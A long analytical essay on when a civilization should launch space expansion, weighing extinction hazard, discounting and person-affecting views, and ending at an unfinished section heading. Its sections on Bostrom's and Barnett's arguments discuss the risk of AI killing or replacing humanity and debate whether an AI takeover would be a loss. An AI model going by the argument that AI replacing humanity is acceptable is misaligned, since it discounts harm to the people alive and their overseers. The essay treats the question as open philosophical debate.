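Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the world is very dangerous should place less value on reducing that danger. If each century has the same value and a 20 percent risk of being the last, the expected value of the whole future is only four times that of the present century. Preventing one catastrophe achieves little if another will probably come soon afterwards. Thorstad suggests that the same reasoning lowers the value of other efforts to improve the long-term future. On this argument, better values are worth less when risk is high because they will guide fewer people for less time.

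This reduces the value of both options by the same factor. Let F be the expected value of an ideal expansion, counted from the day it begins and allowing for every danger that settlers will face. Launching now is worth aF. Waiting is worth bF times the chance of getting through the wait. Dividing F by 10 billion does not change which option is worth more, so Thorstad's argument does not by itself favour launching or waiting.

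Permanent danger changes the comparison between delay and error. If a civilization spread among the stars faces the same yearly risk of extinction as one at home, say one in 10,000, the average civilization lasts 10,000 years after it launches and never leaves its own galaxy. Delay then loses no distant galaxies, because nobody would have reached them. But waiting 1,000 years still uses up a tenth of a civilization's expected lifetime. Mistakes would also be more likely to last until the civilization dies out. If settlers have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of correcting an error and a one-in-5,000 chance of dying out, they will die out first two times in three.

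Thorstad's argument is stronger against spending large sums now to get the launch date right. In one of Tarsney's models, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, starting a thousand years from now. In that model, a million dollars spent on reducing extinction risk does more good than the same money spent on global health only if the later risk of extinction is below about one in 7,400 a year. Thorstad points out that new colonies would need time to grow before they sent out their own. If each takes a thousand years, the threshold falls to about one in 69,000 a year.

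*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues against expecting a constant risk of extinction. At Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems far too pessimistic. The reply distinguishes dangers that recur every year, like asteroids and nuclear war, from those that a civilization faces once, like the invention of superintelligent AI. It adds that when the rate is uncertain, the chance of long-run survival depends mostly on the lower estimates. If Stern's rate and one a tenth as high are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, the same as at a constant rate of one in 5,900 a year.

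The reply also includes a guess of a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will make humanity permanently safe. A commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 percent, and the answer was that it was a subjective judgement. The exact figure matters little to the launch date. An expansion in a permanently safe world might reach billions of galaxies, while one in a permanently dangerous world would end within its first few thousand light years. Nearly all the expected value therefore lies in the safe world, even at 0.5 percent, and a civilization should choose the launch date that would be best in that world.

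### Safety matters more than galaxies

The hazard rate affects these results far more than the expansion of the universe does. Ord's estimate of the natural risk alone is 5,500 times d. Even in a universe crowded with rivals, where each year of delay loses one part in 260 million, the natural risk is 260 times that loss. One might object that the cosmology is beside the point, because the decision depends on whether a civilization can survive while it deliberates.

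This is largely correct, and it makes reducing the hazard valuable. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, with the gap halving every 500 years, a civilization can expect at most 81 percent of the achievable value. If it could reduce the hazard to one in 100,000 before it began to wait, it could expect 96 percent. Stopping the universe from expanding would bring no noticeable gain. Even so, the expansion means that a perfectly safe civilization whose values improved at this speed would have no reason to wait beyond about 10,900 years, or about 8,700 if rivals were taking galaxies at the faster rate.

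In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, MacAskill draws a related distinction between the average value of the future and its length. Length is close to all or nothing, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions. Average value could fall anywhere between the best possible and the worst. He notes that raising the average matters more if another civilization would use the same resources about as well as we would. Such a civilization would make the hazard less important in the break-even formula. If rivals would produce half as much value with the galaxies as we would, our extinction loses only half of what the formula assumes, so we can count the hazard at half its rate.

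The hazard may also be a weaker reason to hurry, because launching would not always remove it. Suppose there is a one-in-six danger over the next century, which then disappears permanently. If launching today would put settlers beyond its reach, waiting a century would forfeit a sixth of the future, and values would have to improve by a fifth to compensate. But if the danger would follow the settlers, they would face the same risk whether they left now or later. Waiting would then forfeit only the galaxies that become unreachable in that century, about one part in 55 million.

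Which case is closer to the truth depends on the danger. *High risk, low reward* argues that settling other planets would protect people well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. Thorstad thinks nearby settlements would give little protection against engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligent machine, since anything able to take over the Earth could probably reach Mars. A civilization spread over many light years might have years of warning, but spreading that far would take thousands of years. Self-copying probes sent to other galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light would get away sooner, although a hostile machine could send faster ones after them.

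By Ord's estimates, natural risks make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. If the other risks threaten settlers as much as they threaten people on Earth, a launch removes a hazard of about one in a million a year, even in a century as dangerous as Ord believes this one to be. With the gap halving every 500 years, counting only that hazard instead of the total risk means waiting 4,700 years rather than launching at once.

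## How pure time preference changes the comparison

The break-even formula gives a happy life the same weight whether someone lives it next year or in a billion years. Many economists would give the later life less weight. If they are right, even a fairly short wait would greatly reduce the value of expanding, because a discount of 1 percent a year is 55 million times the yearly loss from the expansion of space.

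### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually work out a discount rate with a formula due to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate on goods = r + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. The term r is the rate of pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later.

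The growth term ηg is a good reason to discount money, but it does not apply to the launch decision. As Ord points out, measuring wellbeing directly already accounts for rich people gaining less from a dollar.

The Stern Review set r equal to its 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Mogensen explains in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that Stern rejected pure time preference as ethically indefensible. So a civilization that has already counted the extinction hazard should not subtract the 0.1 percent again. Nordhaus, an economist who thought cutting emissions was less urgent, used a much higher r that does reflect pure time preference. Mogensen gives his figure as 1.5 percent, while a table in Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* gives 1 percent for Nordhaus's 2008 work.

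People also discount because they may die before a benefit arrives. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that each person has a constant chance of dying each year and that humanity has a constant chance of dying out. A selfish person discounts at roughly the sum of these two risks. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts only for extinction, because it will have members to enjoy the benefit as long as humanity survives. Individual mortality therefore gives a civilization no reason to discount benefits to its descendants.

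### The discounted break-even

With a pure rate r, postponing the whole expansion by T years multiplies its value by e^(−rT). Leaving aside the hazard and the lost galaxies, waiting is better when b × e^(−rT) is greater than a, which means

T < ln(b/a)/r.

The table gives the longest worthwhile wait for improvements of different sizes. The first column uses Stern's figure as if it were a pure rate.

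| Share of achievable value, now and after waiting | At 0.1 percent | At 1 percent | At 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent to 55 percent | 95 years | 9.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 50 percent to 100 percent | 693 years | 69 years | 46 years |
| 1 percent to 100 percent | 4,605 years | 461 years | 307 years |

Doubling the value of the future justifies a wait of more than three billion years if there is no discounting and no danger, but only 46 years at Nordhaus's pure time preference rate of 1.5 percent a year. To justify the delay at a rate of 0.1 percent, MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate would have to make the future 22,000 times better. At 1.5 percent, the required improvement rises to about 10^65 times.

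Pure time preference adds to the hazard rate in the formula. With a pure rate of 1 percent a year and no hazard, the longest wait that a doubling can justify is 69 years, and adding a hazard of one in 1,000 a year shortens it to 63. A civilization can reduce its hazard by making itself safer before it starts to wait, but this doesn't lower its rate of pure time preference.

Short waits can still be worthwhile if values improve quickly. On the earlier path, where the gap to the best achievable value halves every 500 years, a civilization with a pure rate of 1 percent should launch at once, while one with a rate of 0.1 percent should wait about 130 years. If AI advisers halved the gap every two and a half years, the best wait would be about ten years at 1 percent and eight at 1.5 percent. Someone who discounts as Nordhaus did would have to reject centuries of reflection, but could accept the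 few years that *For A Deep Reflection* proposes.

### A smaller prize

Discounting also reduces the value of the later expansion that the civilization is waiting for. The volume that settlers can reach grows as the cube of time, so in ten times as many years they can reach a thousand times as many stars. But an exponential discount eventually outweighs any such growth. At 0.1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much as a life today, and a life 100,000 years from now counts about 1/10^43 as much.

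If stars are spread evenly through space and each yields a steady stream of value once settled, then at a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent a year, 99 percent of the expansion's discounted value arises in the first 10,000 years. At 1.5 percent, it arises in the first 670 years. The speed of the probes doesn't change these figures, because faster probes multiply the number of settled stars by the same factor at every date.

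With pure time preference, settling other galaxies has almost no present value. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and by the time anyone could reach it, a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year would have divided the value of settling it by a number with more than a thousand digits. Multiplying the result by 20 billion galaxies would hardly change it, so on this view nobody should spend anything on an intergalactic probe.

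With pure time preference, the value that remains comes from expansion among the nearest stars. If expansion proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light and there are about 0.003 stars per cubic light year, then at a rate of 1.5 percent a year it is worth about 22 times as much as one star used well from today. At 0.1 percent it is worth about 75,000 times as much. Without discounting, the reachable universe offers about 10^22 stars. Discounting therefore means that a year's delay loses a much larger share of a much smaller total. Someone who discounts steeply should hurry to settle nearby stars and be indifferent to more distant ones.

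Discounting also weakens the argument for launching early and correcting mistakes afterwards. Suppose settlers have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of correcting an error. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, nearly all the discounted value arises long before a correction is likely, so the error does 97 percent as much damage as a permanent one. At 0.1 percent, it does 68 percent as much. This is a reason to get values right before leaving, but only if the civilization can do so within the short delay that the same discount rate allows.

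### The case against pure time preference

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference between generations. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick also opposed it. Their basic argument is impartiality. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on the year.

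The economist Tyler Cowen offers a further argument, which Greaves illustrates with a woman called Sarah who could live either in this century or in the next. If her life would be slightly better in the next century and nobody else would be affected, it seems better for her to live then. But at a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, a life a century from now gets only 22 percent as much weight as a life today, so the discounter must judge the later life worse.

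Someone who discounts future wellbeing must also decide how much weight to give the past. If the weights keep rising as one goes backwards, then at 1.5 percent a year a single death 2,000 years ago was as bad as ten trillion deaths today. If the past instead gets the same weight as the present, people at different dates will disagree about the same choice even when they have the same information. At 1 percent a year, people in 2100 would refuse to give up one unit of wellbeing to create two units in 2200, because they would count the two units as 0.74. People in 2200 would think their ancestors had chosen badly, and the ancestors could have predicted this. Greaves notes that this is only foreseeable regret, which is less serious than adopting a plan that one knows one will later abandon.

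Ordinary opinion is less clear. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 percent of people said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks that on balance the study supports discounting. Frederick suspected that the question encouraged people to think they ought to discount, and that some doubted the future lives would be saved.

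### Sacrifice and present preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that morality would demand too much without pure time preference. Investment makes resources grow, so a generation that cared equally about all later ones would have a strong reason to save nearly everything for them. Arrow calculated that under plausible conditions it would have to save at least two thirds of its income. Greaves points out that this is harder to accept than a demand that the rich give to the poor, because the people who benefit would be richer than those who save.

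One reply is to use a higher η, which gives less weight to extra consumption by the rich and so reduces the required saving without discounting anyone for being born late. Another, which Greaves finds in Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that future wellbeing can be just as valuable as present wellbeing even if nobody has a duty to maximize the total. On this view, people are allowed to keep some of their income for themselves for the same reason they are allowed to buy their children presents, without believing that strangers matter less.

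Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice also has little bearing on when to launch. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a rich civilization could launch its probes, or wait, without having to live on a third of its income. The worry might justify refusing to pay for a costly launch, but it does not show that a settlement in a million years is worth less than the same settlement today.

Some argue instead that a government should follow the preferences of its citizens, who are impatient. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts part of this. If someone wants a pleasure now and not in eight years, a theory that counts satisfied preferences has to count that one, however irrational it seems. But the argument fails between generations, because the people who would gain by the delay are different from the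 people who prefer not to wait, and the impatience of present citizens isn't evidence of what settlers born in a million years would want.

There is also a technical argument for discounting. If the future is infinite, the sum of its value may be infinite too, and two futures with infinite sums can't be ranked by comparing those sums. Discounting usually makes the sums finite. But Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough, and she gives the example of 10^−100 percent a year. A rate that small would not affect the decision about when to launch.

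### Whether partiality supports a constant rate

Mogensen's argument for discounting starts from the common belief that parents may, and to some extent must, care more about their own children than about strangers. Kinship weakens with each generation of descendants, so concern based on it should weaken too. On this view, later people still have the same moral status as earlier ones, just as a man who loves his wife most need not think that other women matter less.

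Mogensen argues that partiality towards one's own descendants can extend to the whole next generation, because a generation acting together can have reasons that none of its members has alone. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them if they act together. They should save their own children, although neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, humanity as a whole could favour the next generation over later ones. Settling the universe would be a good example of a decision that a civilization makes as a whole.

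Parfit objected that kinship cannot justify a constant rate of pure time preference. We give our descendants extra weight on top of the concern we owe to everyone. As the relationship grows more distant, the extra weight disappears, but the basic concern remains. Mogensen agrees and tests a constant rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, one unit of wellbeing for someone alive today would count as much as 1,710 units for a descendant 500 years from now. Nobody should value a distant descendant less than a living stranger, so this would be acceptable only if we could also favour ourselves over living strangers by 1,710 to one, which Mogensen thinks is excessive.

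Mogensen considers the objection that humanity as a whole has no living strangers. He answers that we could have discovered people on other planets, and that it is morally irrelevant that we haven't. How we should treat such people therefore still limits how far we may discount our descendants. He concludes that the weight we give our descendants should probably never fall below one in 500.

Lloyd defends a stronger view, on which nearness in time itself strengthens our duties. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. If the discount rate is constant, that choice implies a rate of at least 0.26 percent a year, at which one life today would outweigh a billion lives about 8,000 years from now. Lloyd finds it extremely implausible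 that one life could outweigh a billion at any distance in time, so he too concludes that the weight must level off above zero. He suggests that the final level might be somewhat below one in 500.

Both figures are judgements about cases, and a different floor would be defensible. But any floor large enough to respect the basic concern we owe to strangers has the same effect on the launch decision. With a floor of one in 500, a future of 10^22 settled stars counts as much as 2 × 10^19 stars would without discounting. With a floor of one in a million, it counts as much as 10^16 stars. Nearly all the value of the expansion comes so late that its weight has already reached the floor, so postponing it by ten thousand years doesn't change that weight. The cost of delay again consists of the lost galaxies and the hazard, and the long waits that a constant discount rate ruled out become reasonable.

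A falling rate creates a practical difficulty. Each generation gives extra weight to its near descendants, who would benefit from settling nearby stars soon, so it may approve of a thousand-year wait in principle but prefer that the wait begin after its own launch. Mogensen thinks this sort of inconsistency is not irrational, because a society at two dates consists of different people with different loyalties. Lloyd compares it to a man who sets up a museum for his first wife, an archaeologist, knowing that after her death he will marry a cancer researcher and have reason to spend the money on the second wife's work instead. He may have good reason to bind himself now. But a civilization that bound its descendants to a long wait would need some authority to enforce it, which raises Hanson's worry about a government that never ends again.

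### Uncertainty about the rate

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a civilization unsure which rate is correct should average the weights that the candidate rates give to each future date, rather than average the rates. High rates reduce the weight of the distant future to almost nothing, so the average weight of distant dates depends almost entirely on the lowest rate. For example, if zero, 0.1 percent and 1.5 percent are equally likely to be the right rate of pure time preference, the average weight never falls below one third, because a zero rate gives every date a weight of one.

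| Years from now | Weight at 0.1 percent | Weight at 1.5 percent | Average weight, including a rate of zero | Constant yearly rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.51 percent |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.34 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.0000003 | 0.46 | 0.08 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | effectively 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 percent |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.33 | 0.0001 percent |

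After a few thousand years the average weight settles at one third, the probability of a zero rate. For someone who gave impartiality only a 1 percent chance of being right, the weight would settle at 0.01, still five times as high as Mogensen's minimum. Uncertainty therefore affects the choice of a launch date in much the same way as partiality. It reduces the value of the expansion, but delay loses little more of that value than it would without discounting.

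Weitzman applied his argument to the discount rate on goods, using the opinions of 2,160 economists. Greaves describes a puzzle that Christian Gollier raised about the argument. One can ask what a present cost would amount to at a future date, instead of what a future benefit is worth today. Averaging those amounts across the possible rates favours the highest rate. In the example above, the effective rate over a thousand years would be 1.39 percent instead of 0.08 percent. Greaves says that the standard theory of choice under uncertainty does not in general support either method.

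For pure time preference, the choice of method depends on what the rival views agree on. Weitzman's average fits if they agree on how much a life today matters and disagree about later lives. Gollier's alternative fits if they agree about lives a thousand years from now and disagree about the present. At 1.5 percent a year, a life today would then count for more than three million of those later lives. The first case seems closer to what people who discount believe, since they usually accept that present people matter as much as impartial philosophers say they do, and claim only that later people matter less. If so, even a strong suspicion that Nordhaus was right is a poor reason to rush an expansion whose effects would last for billions of years.

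## How person-affecting views change the comparison

Someone who does not discount the future can still deny that early settlement is worth much. Bostrom's 10^29 lives per second of delay are a loss only if it is bad that possible people never exist. Many people think that morality asks us to help people who exist, and that someone who never exists loses nothing. If they are right, the cost of delaying expansion nearly disappears. So does most of the cost of expanding with mistaken values, because that cost also falls on people who do not yet exist.

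### Whose lives count

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley compares gifts to two charities. One gift prevents malaria and gives someone alive today 70 more years of good life. The other reduces the risk of nuclear war and adds about 700 years of good life in expectation, nearly all of them far in the future. Anyone who adds up the years will choose the second charity. A person-affecting view allows the opposite choice, because it makes the importance of someone's welfare depend on when they exist, or on whether they will exist whatever we do.

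On the present-people view, only those alive at the time of the choice count. The necessary-people view adds everyone who will exist whichever option we choose, including people not yet born. Both views ignore the happiness and suffering of everyone else. Under the asymmetry, by contrast, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy life does not make it better. This fits the common opinion that it would be wrong for a couple to conceive a child certain to live in agony, but not wrong for them to decline to have a happy one.

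In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen express the idea behind person-affecting views as the principle that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, then filling a galaxy with happy settlers is not better for the settlers. Philosophers dispute that premise, and someone who thinks existence can benefit a person could accept the principle and still want galaxies full of people.

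### Why settlers of distant galaxies rarely count

Each of us grew from one particular sperm and egg, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Launching this year instead of next would change who works where, who travels and who meets whom, and within a few generations it would change who was born almost everywhere. Bostrom points out in a footnote to "Astronomical Waste" that our actions typically decide which future people there will be, so they make hardly anyone in the future better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs.

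Suppose the Athenians launch at once, and a million years later a woman is born into slavery in another galaxy. Her life is hard but worth living. If the Athenians had waited until they rejected slavery, settlers would still have reached that galaxy, but she would never have been born. The early launch therefore did not make her worse off. The non-identity problem is that founding a slave society seems wrong when a free one was possible, even though nobody in the slave society would have benefited from the better choice.

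By the same reasoning, delay causes no loss, because the people who would have lived in a galaxy that becomes unreachable never exist to be deprived of it. A small example shows how the views differ, though it greatly exaggerates the loss from delay. If a civilization launches now, it founds a settlement of 990 people with a wellbeing of 5 each and 10 people with a wellbeing of −5 each. If it waits, it founds a settlement of 970 people, all with a wellbeing of 5. Nobody at home gains or loses, and no settler would exist in both cases.

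| View | Value of launching now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 4,900 | 4,850 | Launch now |
| Present-people view | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Necessary-people view | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Asymmetry | −50 | 0 | Wait |

### People who die while waiting

In 2003, Bostrom first considered the case in which nobody alive at the time would live to use the resources of space. On a person-affecting view, extinction would then cost each of the six billion people alive about 40 years of life. That would be a huge disaster, but of the same order as world poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important aim among several. He did not conclude that someone with this view should stop caring about expansion.

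Bostrom argued that medicine might be able to stop ageing within our lifetimes. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 percent. A few people alive today might then enjoy billions of subjective years. On a person-affecting view, unlike the total view, it is not enough that humanity survives to settle space, because the people alive today must survive too. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

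About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion now alive. If a new technology would prevent these deaths, and dying in a catastrophe would be as bad for each victim as dying of ageing, then on a person-affecting view, reducing catastrophic risk by one percentage point justifies delaying the technology by about 16 months. On the total view, Bostrom estimated that the same reduction would justify a delay of over ten million years.

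### Bostrom on superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this balance to artificial intelligence, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If there is a probability x that the AI kills everyone at once, they can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 unless x is above 97 percent.

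That calculation compares building it immediately with never building it. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of zero for a starting risk of 5 percent, about eight months for 20 percent, and about nine years for 50 percent. Very slow safety progress also favours building it soon, unless the initial risk is extreme, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

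These short waits depend partly on a simplification. To give people 40 years on average with a constant death rate, Bostrom has to set the rate at 2.5 percent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real deaths are concentrated among the old. The best waiting time in his formula depends on the death rate at the moment of deployment, so with realistic rates, a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting nine or ten years instead of eight months. The conclusion that a person-affecting utilitarian should accept considerable risk still holds, but there is much less reason to rush.

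Bostrom also notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now, and allowing for this caution lengthens the best wait. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from a shorter wait and less to lose. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent.

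On LessWrong, several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to counting only years of life, because existing people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a longer wait, but said concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. He said he would not call the person-affecting stance correct all things considered, only a possible part of a more plausible view. Another reader pointed out that the model has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. This is a serious omission, because such a future would harm existing people, and a long lifespan would make it worse. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

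### Barnett on pausing AI

Matthew Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that people misapply Bostrom's 2003 argument when they use it to support a pause. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity could settle the universe. If those systems had experiences, their happiness would count as much as ours on the total view. The loss would then be only the difference between what they achieved and what we would have achieved, as it would be for galaxies settled by alien rivals. Barnett concludes that a takeover's clearest harm would be to the people alive when it happens, and that we should weigh this against the harm a pause would do to the same people.

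In his example, a ten-year pause would halve a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. If AI could otherwise have prevented the deaths of those ten years, the pause would result in around 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, to save an expected 1 percent. One commenter agreed that if future lives have no weight, a pause fails this test when it removes less than about one percentage point of risk per year, but he expected it to remove more. So as far as present people are concerned, they disagreed largely about a factual question, how much risk a pause would remove.

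They disagreed more deeply about the AI civilization. Critics replied that its members might have no experiences or might want nothing we would recognize as valuable. Barnett answered that an AI civilization could as easily turn out better than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But if value is fragile, most sets of goals would produce very little of it, so not knowing an AI's goals is a reason to expect a large loss. People still disagree about whether training on human writing would bring an AI's goals close to ours.

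Barnett also suggested that most people care more about individuals than about the species. He thinks they would prefer a century of utopia for everyone alive, followed by a painless end and colonization by sentient aliens, to two years of hell after which other humans carry on. They probably would, but the choice ties humanity's survival to extreme misery for everyone now alive, so we can't infer from it how much they would give up to reduce a small risk of extinction.

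### Delaying medicine and delaying launches

All these arguments concern technology that would keep people alive. In 2003 Bostrom emphasized speed because people would need advanced technology to survive until they could benefit from colonization. It does not follow that they need early colonization. A civilization could cure ageing, collect the sun's energy and let everyone grow rich without launching any probes.

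One star has ample resources for this. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Divided equally among everyone alive, its output would give each person about 2,400 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. Even a small fraction of that would remove material poverty. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. If wellbeing levels off in this way as wealth grows, a second star would add almost nothing to the lives of people alive today.

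Distant galaxies could not help people alive today, since a trip to Andromeda and a reply would take at least five million years. Postponing launches by 10,000 years would deprive present people of nothing they could use, whereas each year's delay in life-saving medicine could lead to 62 million of their deaths. Nearby stars are a partial exception, because a round trip to the nearest at 80 percent of light speed takes under 11 years, and some living people would very much like to go or to hear what others found there. A ban would disappoint them, but habitats around the sun could satisfy many of the same wishes.

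The hazard rate, which determined most of the waiting times on the total view, also no longer affects the launch decision. A catastrophe during the wait would kill everyone at home, but an early launch would save only the people aboard, and a 30-gram probe cannot carry anyone. If a ship could take 10,000 people beyond the reach of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century, it would save about 1,700 lives in expectation, about as many people as now die every 14 minutes. The people who stayed behind would gain nothing from knowing that humanity would continue, unless they cared about that for its own sake.

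The person-affecting objection to a long reflection is an objection to halting technological progress. If MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate meant living with today's medicine, everyone now alive would die near the beginning. If medicine and industry continued to advance and humanity delayed only the launch of space probes, people alive today would lose very little.

Delaying space expansion without also delaying technology that would help people alive today may be difficult. The machines that would mine asteroids to build solar collectors could also build probes, and a superintelligence that could cure ageing could probably design them. If the only reliable way to prevent launches were to hold back this technology, waiting would lead to millions of preventable deaths a year. Present people would also have to live under whatever authority enforced the ban. On the present-people and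 necessary-people views, those burdens might outweigh the benefit of waiting, since preventing mistakes in distant settlements has no value on either view.

### Present people who could use galaxies

The argument that present people lose little from late launches assumes that they cannot benefit from more than one star. Bostrom did not think this certain, because future technology might turn resources into wellbeing by expanding people's minds or lengthening their subjective lives. He saw no clear reason why these benefits must level off. If 10^22 stars were shared equally among everyone now alive, each person would get about 1.2 trillion, nearly five times as many as the Milky Way contains.

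People alive today would have to live extraordinarily long to use the resources of other galaxies. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a case in which medicine stops ageing and everyone keeps a 30-year-old American's 0.13 percent yearly chance of death. Life expectancy would then be about 770 years. Each person would have a 27 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.00022 percent chance of surviving for 10,000, so about 18,000 of the people alive today would reach 10,000 years. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and to have an even chance of living that long, someone would need a yearly risk of death below one in 3.6 million. Freezing the brain after death might gain time, but it would not reduce the later risk of accidents. Copying the mind onto a computer and keeping backups looks more promising, if the copy has experiences and counts as the same person.

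*Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, argues that even a modest chance of such possibilities should dominate the calculations of anyone who counts only necessary people, because the amounts at stake are so large. Bostrom had similarly reasoned that a 1 percent chance of an astronomical good could still have astronomical expected value. If each person's wellbeing rises in proportion to their resources and they live long enough to collect them, a year's delay again loses one part in 5.5 billion, or about 220 of each person's 1.2 trillion stars. Each person's chance of dying within the year is now about 0.76 percent on average, an expected loss 42 million times as large. Even in the case most favourable to expansion, present people should therefore put medicine and safety far ahead of an early launch.

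The launch date would matter more if leaving protected people from death, because someone who sent copies of herself to many stars would be harder to kill than someone with a single home. Her yearly chance of death would then replace the hazard rate in the break-even formula. If that chance were one in a million, waiting 10,000 years would reduce what she could expect by about 1 percent. Backups around the sun would make that loss smaller if they were nearly as safe as copies at other stars.

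Whether copies count as people who already exist depends on the theory of personal identity. A person could not go on enjoying galaxies that had lost contact with each other as a single mind, so she would have to split. On one theory, a person who splits was several people all along, and each copy counts as someone who already exists. The number of people who count could then grow without limit, and the total view's reasons for expansion would return. On another theory, splitting ends the original person and creates new ones, who don't count. Gustafsson and Kosonen also raise a doubt about a single long-lived copy. If what matters in survival is direct memory, not an unbroken chain of memories, the original would have no reason to care about an uploaded mind as her continuation once it had gradually replaced its old memories.

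Most people's wellbeing probably rises less than proportionally with resources, perhaps by the same amount each time their resources multiply by ten. Going from today's average energy use to an equal share of the sun's output takes about 13 tenfold increases, and reaching an equal share of every reachable star's output takes 22 more. On this assumption, present people who live long enough still have much to gain from expanding eventually, but a delay of 10,000 years would reduce that gain by less than a millionth of what one tenfold increase adds.

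### What remains of the cost of mistaken values

The present-people and necessary-people views give a civilization little reason to perfect its values before it settles other galaxies. If the society that treats its digital minds as software spread to a billion galaxies, the loss would fall on minds that exist only because of the launch, so on these views it would not count. Digital minds already running at home would count, along with the people and animals now alive, so a civilization would still have reason to correct its values for their sake.

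Person-affecting views might also count aliens, since an alien born before our influence reaches its world exists whatever we choose, and a slave-holding expansion could harm it. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* argues that there could be vast numbers of such aliens if technology has given other civilizations very long lives. However, radiation from our activities may be enough to change who is born, and it travels faster than probes. At 80 percent of light speed, a probe reaches a world a million light years away 250,000 years after the first light from its launch, so an alien born before that light arrives would have to live at least that long to be harmed.

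Many people will find it incredible that founding a slave society in space is no worse than founding a free one. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) defends a view that avoids this conclusion and keeps the asymmetry. On this view, the happiness of possible people makes it permissible to create them but does not require it. If we do create people with lives worth living, we can have a duty to create those who will suffer less instead of different people who will suffer more. A civilization would then do nothing wrong by letting galaxies become unreachable, but it could do wrong by settling them badly. It would lose almost nothing by delaying, and any reduction in the settlers' suffering could justify a long wait.

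The asymmetry has the same effect, but more strongly. With ten billion people around each of 10^22 stars, a settled universe would hold 10^32 people at a time. If one in a million had a life worse than nothing, 10^26 people would be miserable, more than ten quadrillion times the number alive today. The happiness of the others would not offset their misery, so halving the rate of miserable lives would halve the harm. Losing galaxies while the civilization learned how to do this would not count as a loss, because fewer miserable people would ever live. Unless expansion would benefit somebody already alive, the asymmetry supports waiting until the risk of creating such lives is zero, which may mean never leaving.

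## When an expanding civilization could be worse than none

People who count only the misery of future settlers have a strong reason never to expand into space. People who also give happy lives full weight could agree if they suspect that a settled universe would contain more misery than happiness. On the total view, such a universe would be worse than an empty one, and reaching more galaxies would make it even worse.

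### Below zero

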